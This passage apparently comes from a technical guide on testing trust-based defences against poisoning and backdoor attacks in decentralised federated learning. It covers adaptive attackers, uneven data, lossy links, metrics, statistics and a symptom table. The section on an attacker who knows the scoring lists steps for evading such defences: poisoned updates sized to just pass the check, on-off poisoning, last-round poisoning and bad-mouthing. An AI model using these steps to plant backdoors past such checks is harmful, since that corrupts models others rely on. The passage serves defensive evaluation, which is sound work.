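| Trust score, screening and trimming | 98.4% ± 0.2 | 95.3% ± 1.6 | 4.2% and 11.5% |

The running score did no better than a weight based on the current round alone, because these attackers poisoned every time they took part and one round was as informative as a long record. Showing that memory helps requires an attack that can go undetected in a single round, such as occasional poisoning or small, consistent manipulation. Screening kept out most of the malicious updates but lowered accuracy by about a point on very uneven data. That loss may be acceptable in a system that rewards participants for each accepted update.

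Claims of a large average gain need the same scrutiny. Justine reports in *SwarmShield* that excluding peers whose models are far from the centre of a cluster improved accuracy on small colour photographs by an average of 24.8%. Shrestha and Joshi's system gained 25.6 points over plain averaging on moderately uneven data, but so did the version with no memory. An average over several attacks can also hide an attack that succeeds.

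### An attacker who knows the scoring

A defence should be tested against an attacker that has a copy of its code. *Hammer and Anvil* shows how much this matters in learning with a server. A combined defence stopped four standard attacks. On uneven data, an attacker with full knowledge of the defences beat each individual defence using one to four malicious participants. The combined defences withstood eight malicious participants.

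For a trust-based defence, such an attacker could work as follows:

1. Train a poisoned model, then start from the victim's current model and move part of the way towards the poisoned one.
2. Run the defence's own test on the result, and use repeated halving to find the largest step that still passes. If the poisoned model is 12 away and the limit is 3, the attacker can go a quarter of the way.
3. Repeat the attack with poisoning in every round, every second round, every fourth and every seventh.
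4. Behave honestly until the end and poison only the last few rounds.
5. Let some malicious peers send good models and lie only about other peers' scores.

The fourth step is easy to overlook. With the forgetting factors from the running example, an attacker that poisons only the last three rounds has about as much influence over those rounds as an honest peer has in two, and there are no later rounds of honest training to repair the damage.

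Testers should report the result for each attack instead of an average. They should also run every attack against an unprotected network first, to confirm that the attack does harm.

### Uneven data and lossy links

Researchers usually create uneven data by dividing each class among the peers at random, using a Dirichlet distribution. Lower values of its concentration parameter make the data more uneven. Papers use similar terms for different values of this parameter. The very uneven data in the DFL-C table have a concentration of 0.3, while Shrestha and Joshi's have 0.1. DMTT's experiments use 0.5 throughout. A test should cover at least two levels of unevenness, because a threshold that suits one may reject many honest peers at another.

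Each level of data unevenness also needs a run without attackers, to show how the defence itself affects training. On moderately uneven data, Shrestha and Joshi's screening lowered accuracy by 0.13 points and rejected about a tenth of honest updates. Jia and colleagues found that their trust weights improved accuracy even without attackers, reaching 73.2% at a concentration of 0.1, 4.7 points above plain averaging.

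Few experiments include unreliable links. DART's simulated network had no loss or delay, and DMTT's devices could observe the quality of their links perfectly. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, about a tenth of the machines joined or left every minute. More than 89% of training rounds succeeded with trust-based selection, compared with 64.2% with random selection. But the success rates don't show which machines the system excluded.

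A better test would combine several message-loss rates, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%, with several shares of malicious peers, and count how many honest peers the defence excludes in each case. It should include both scattered losses and losses in bursts, because bursts lower trust scores much more.

### What to measure

Average accuracy does not reveal a backdoor. In the DART experiments, overall performance barely fell even when 90% of peers planted one. Yet once more than 30% of peers did, the backdoor could work on over half of the images containing the trigger in all three datasets. Jia and colleagues tested a backdoor attack but reported only accuracy on clean images, so their result does not show whether the backdoor worked.

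Backdoor success is the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The count should leave out images that already belong to that class. Otherwise, in a test with ten equally common classes, a clean model that classifies every image correctly would have a 10% success rate. A clean model will still misclassify some of the remaining images as the chosen class, so its rate is the right baseline.

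Tests should report exclusion rates for each peer. When Shrestha and Joshi's screening rejected 23% of honest updates, every honest peer may have lost about a quarter of its updates, or about 9 of the 40 honest peers may have lost all of theirs, which would remove their data from training altogether. Shrestha and Joshi acknowledge that their totals do not show which happened.

Testers can check the scoring with little computation before running full training. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) takes the rates at which a defence catches malicious participants and wrongly flags honest ones, draws random verdicts at those rates, and tracks the resulting reputations. In its comparison, AutoDFL let malicious participants reach a reputation of about 0.85 on uneven data with a stealthy backdoor. Such a simulation is optimistic if it draws every honest participant's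 verdicts at the same rate, because a real test may fail the same unusual honest participant every time.

Finally, one run is not enough, because it can be badly misleading. With plain averaging, Shrestha and Joshi's five runs had a standard deviation of 32.8 points, which means at least one ended far below the others. Using the same data and attackers for every method makes the differences clearer. But five pairs of runs are too few to reach p < 0.05 with the Wilcoxon test, which uses only the ranks and signs of the differences. Even if one method wins all five, the two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625. With six pairs, it can fall to 0.031.

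### Matching symptoms to causes

To use this checklist, testers need a log of every peer's accuracy, verdicts, scores, weights and missing messages in each round. Several symptoms have more than one possible cause, so the last column lists a suggested check.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy matches training alone exactly | The peer rejects every neighbour or keeps choosing its own model | Count the accepted neighbours in each round |
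| Accuracy is below training alone, although malicious peers have no weight | Averaging with honest neighbours whose data differ, or too little weight on the peer's own model | Remove the malicious peers and run again |
| Accuracy collapses within a few rounds, although the attacker's score is low | No cap on the size of updates | Compare the lengths of incoming updates |
| Average accuracy is good, but a few peers do very badly | Attackers surround those peers, or their honest neighbours reject them | Look at each peer's neighbours and who accepts it |
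| All scores fall late in training | False alarms from a movement test, or a distance limit that tightens too quickly | Run the test without attackers and plot its failure rate over time |
| The same honest peers fail in almost every round | They hold rare or unusual data | Compare their classes with those of the peers judging them |
| Honest peers' scores fall as packet loss rises | The score counts silence as bad, or the receiver fills gaps with zeros | Separate missing updates from failed tests in the log |
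| A peer passes its neighbours' tests, but its network-wide score falls | Bad-mouthing, or too many rounds of averaging | Recompute the score from first-hand trust alone |
| Attackers' scores stay just above the cut-off | On-off poisoning | Plot the verdicts by round instead of the running score |
| Attackers score as high as honest peers | The test cannot detect the attack, or colluding attackers control the reference point | Test the poisoned update on its own, using the peer's own model as the reference |
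| Accuracy is normal, but backdoor success keeps rising | Attackers keep a small weight, or honest neighbours pass the backdoor on | Add up the attackers' weights, then test the models of honest neighbours for the trigger |
| Changing the trust threshold has no effect | The attack is too crude, or another filter removes the poison first | Turn off the other filters, then try an attacker that knows the scoring |
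| Results differ greatly between runs | The attackers' positions or the division of data matter more than the defence | Use the same positions and data for every method, and run more repetitions |
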